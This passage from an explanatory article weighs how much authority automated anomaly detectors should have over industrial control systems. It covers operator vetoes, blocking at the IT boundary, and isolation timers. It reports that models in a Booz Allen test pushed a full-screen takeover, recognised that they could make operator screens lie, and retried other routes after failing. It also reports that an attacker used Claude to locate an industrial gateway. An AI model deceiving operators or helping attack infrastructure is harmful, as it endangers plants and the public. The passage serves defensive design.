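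Even with enough time, the operator has to be very reliable. To cut the tank's false trips from 53 to 1.7, the operator must veto about 97 per cent of them, at any hour, while letting the real alarms through. That is hard when only about one alarm in 585 is real. An operator who learns to veto every alarm will also meet the target, but the detector will then be useless because real alarms will be vetoed too.

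The attacker may also control what the operator sees. In the Booz Allen test, a model pushed a full-screen takeover to the control room and recognised that it could "make the operator screens lie". An operator whose display falsely shows a healthy process has good reason to veto the detector's response to a real attack. The veto therefore prevents some false trips but doesn't address fast attacks, and it doesn't address deception unless the operator can check a separately wired gauge.

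### Action at the IT boundary only

A plant can also let the detector cut connections between the office network and OT, but never touch a controller. After a false alarm, the PLCs keep running and staff inside the plant can normally still use their operator screens. The detector also acts early in an attack, when a person would have the most trouble keeping up. Sabin notes that even a failed attack can disrupt industrial equipment, because some of it is sensitive to unexpected traffic. Stopping an intruder at the boundary is therefore useful even if the PLCs are well protected.

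This design suits attacks like the intrusion at a water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. According to Alspach, the attacker compromised the office network in January 2026 and then used Anthropic's Claude to identify an industrial gateway and a management platform. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. Cutting the connection at that stage would have blocked a likely route to them without stopping a pump.

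The design does not protect against an attacker who never crosses the boundary. The August advisory concerns PLCs that attackers can reach directly from the internet, and a contractor's infected laptop may connect inside the plant. Some sites also depend on the connection. If an operator remotely supervises a small waterworks that is unstaffed at night, a mistaken cut leaves it unsupervised until someone drives there.

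Authority to block connections from the office network to the process network is the easiest to justify at most plants, provided that engineers first check what crosses the boundary between them. It also fits official advice reasonably well. NSA recommends fail-safe mechanisms and human involvement in critical decisions, and blocking an unfamiliar office computer is rarely a critical decision for the process.

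### Isolations that expire

The last of these limits is a timer that ends an isolation automatically, which helps when a false alarm comes at night and nobody is available to release the equipment. The solar inverters that needed a manual reset in October 2017 had no such timer.

For the tank, the timer would have to expire before the pump runs dry, which happens 12 minutes after the feed valve shuts if the tank is at its normal level. A ten-minute timer would narrowly prevent this, but the attacker may then only have to wait ten minutes. An AI agent can easily do that, and the models in the Booz Allen test often tried another route after a failure.

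Expiry also helps little if the false alarm has a lasting cause. Suppose the process has changed and the detector classifies the new conditions as an attack. After each ten-minute isolation, it takes 90 seconds to raise and confirm another alarm, then isolates the PLC again. The PLC is therefore isolated 87 per cent of the time. A limit on repeat isolations would prevent this, because once the limit was reached the detector could only alert staff.

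Lifting the block in stages would be safer than lifting it all at once. After a few minutes, the firewall could let operators read the PLC's values again while still blocking all commands to it. It would allow commands only after someone had checked the PLC's program. An attacker who waited for the block to expire would gain much less, but this would not help a process that needs frequent commands.

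### Whether learning is the problem

If engineers replaced the tank's learned detector with a fixed formula that made the same mistakes, the pump would run dry just as often, an attacker could trigger the alarm just as easily, and the path to the valve would be as useful to an intruder. Much of the dispute is therefore about automatic action on uncertain evidence. The inverters that tripped in 2016, for example, had fixed limits and no learned component.

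Protective relays also act without approval, and few engineers object to them. But a relay measures something very close to the danger, such as the current that overheats a line, while an anomaly score measures only how unusual the data is. Acting on that score assumes that the unusual data means an attack, that the attack threatens the equipment, and that the chosen action will help. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. A fixed rule that tripped a pump because of an unfamiliar network address would have the same weakness.

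Whether a detector is learned matters more to the objection about unknown failures, and the type of model makes a large difference there. An engineer can read the limits MinMax has learned, so working out when it will raise an alarm may be easier than analysing a conventional program with thousands of interacting rules. An engineer can't read a neural network this way, so its safety case depends on tests that a change in the plant can make obsolete.

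Before connecting any detector to equipment, an engineer should ideally be able to state when it will act and how much harm the action could do at the worst possible moment. With a neural network, the engineer can usually state only the potential harm, so the network should be allowed to take only actions that the plant can tolerate at any time.
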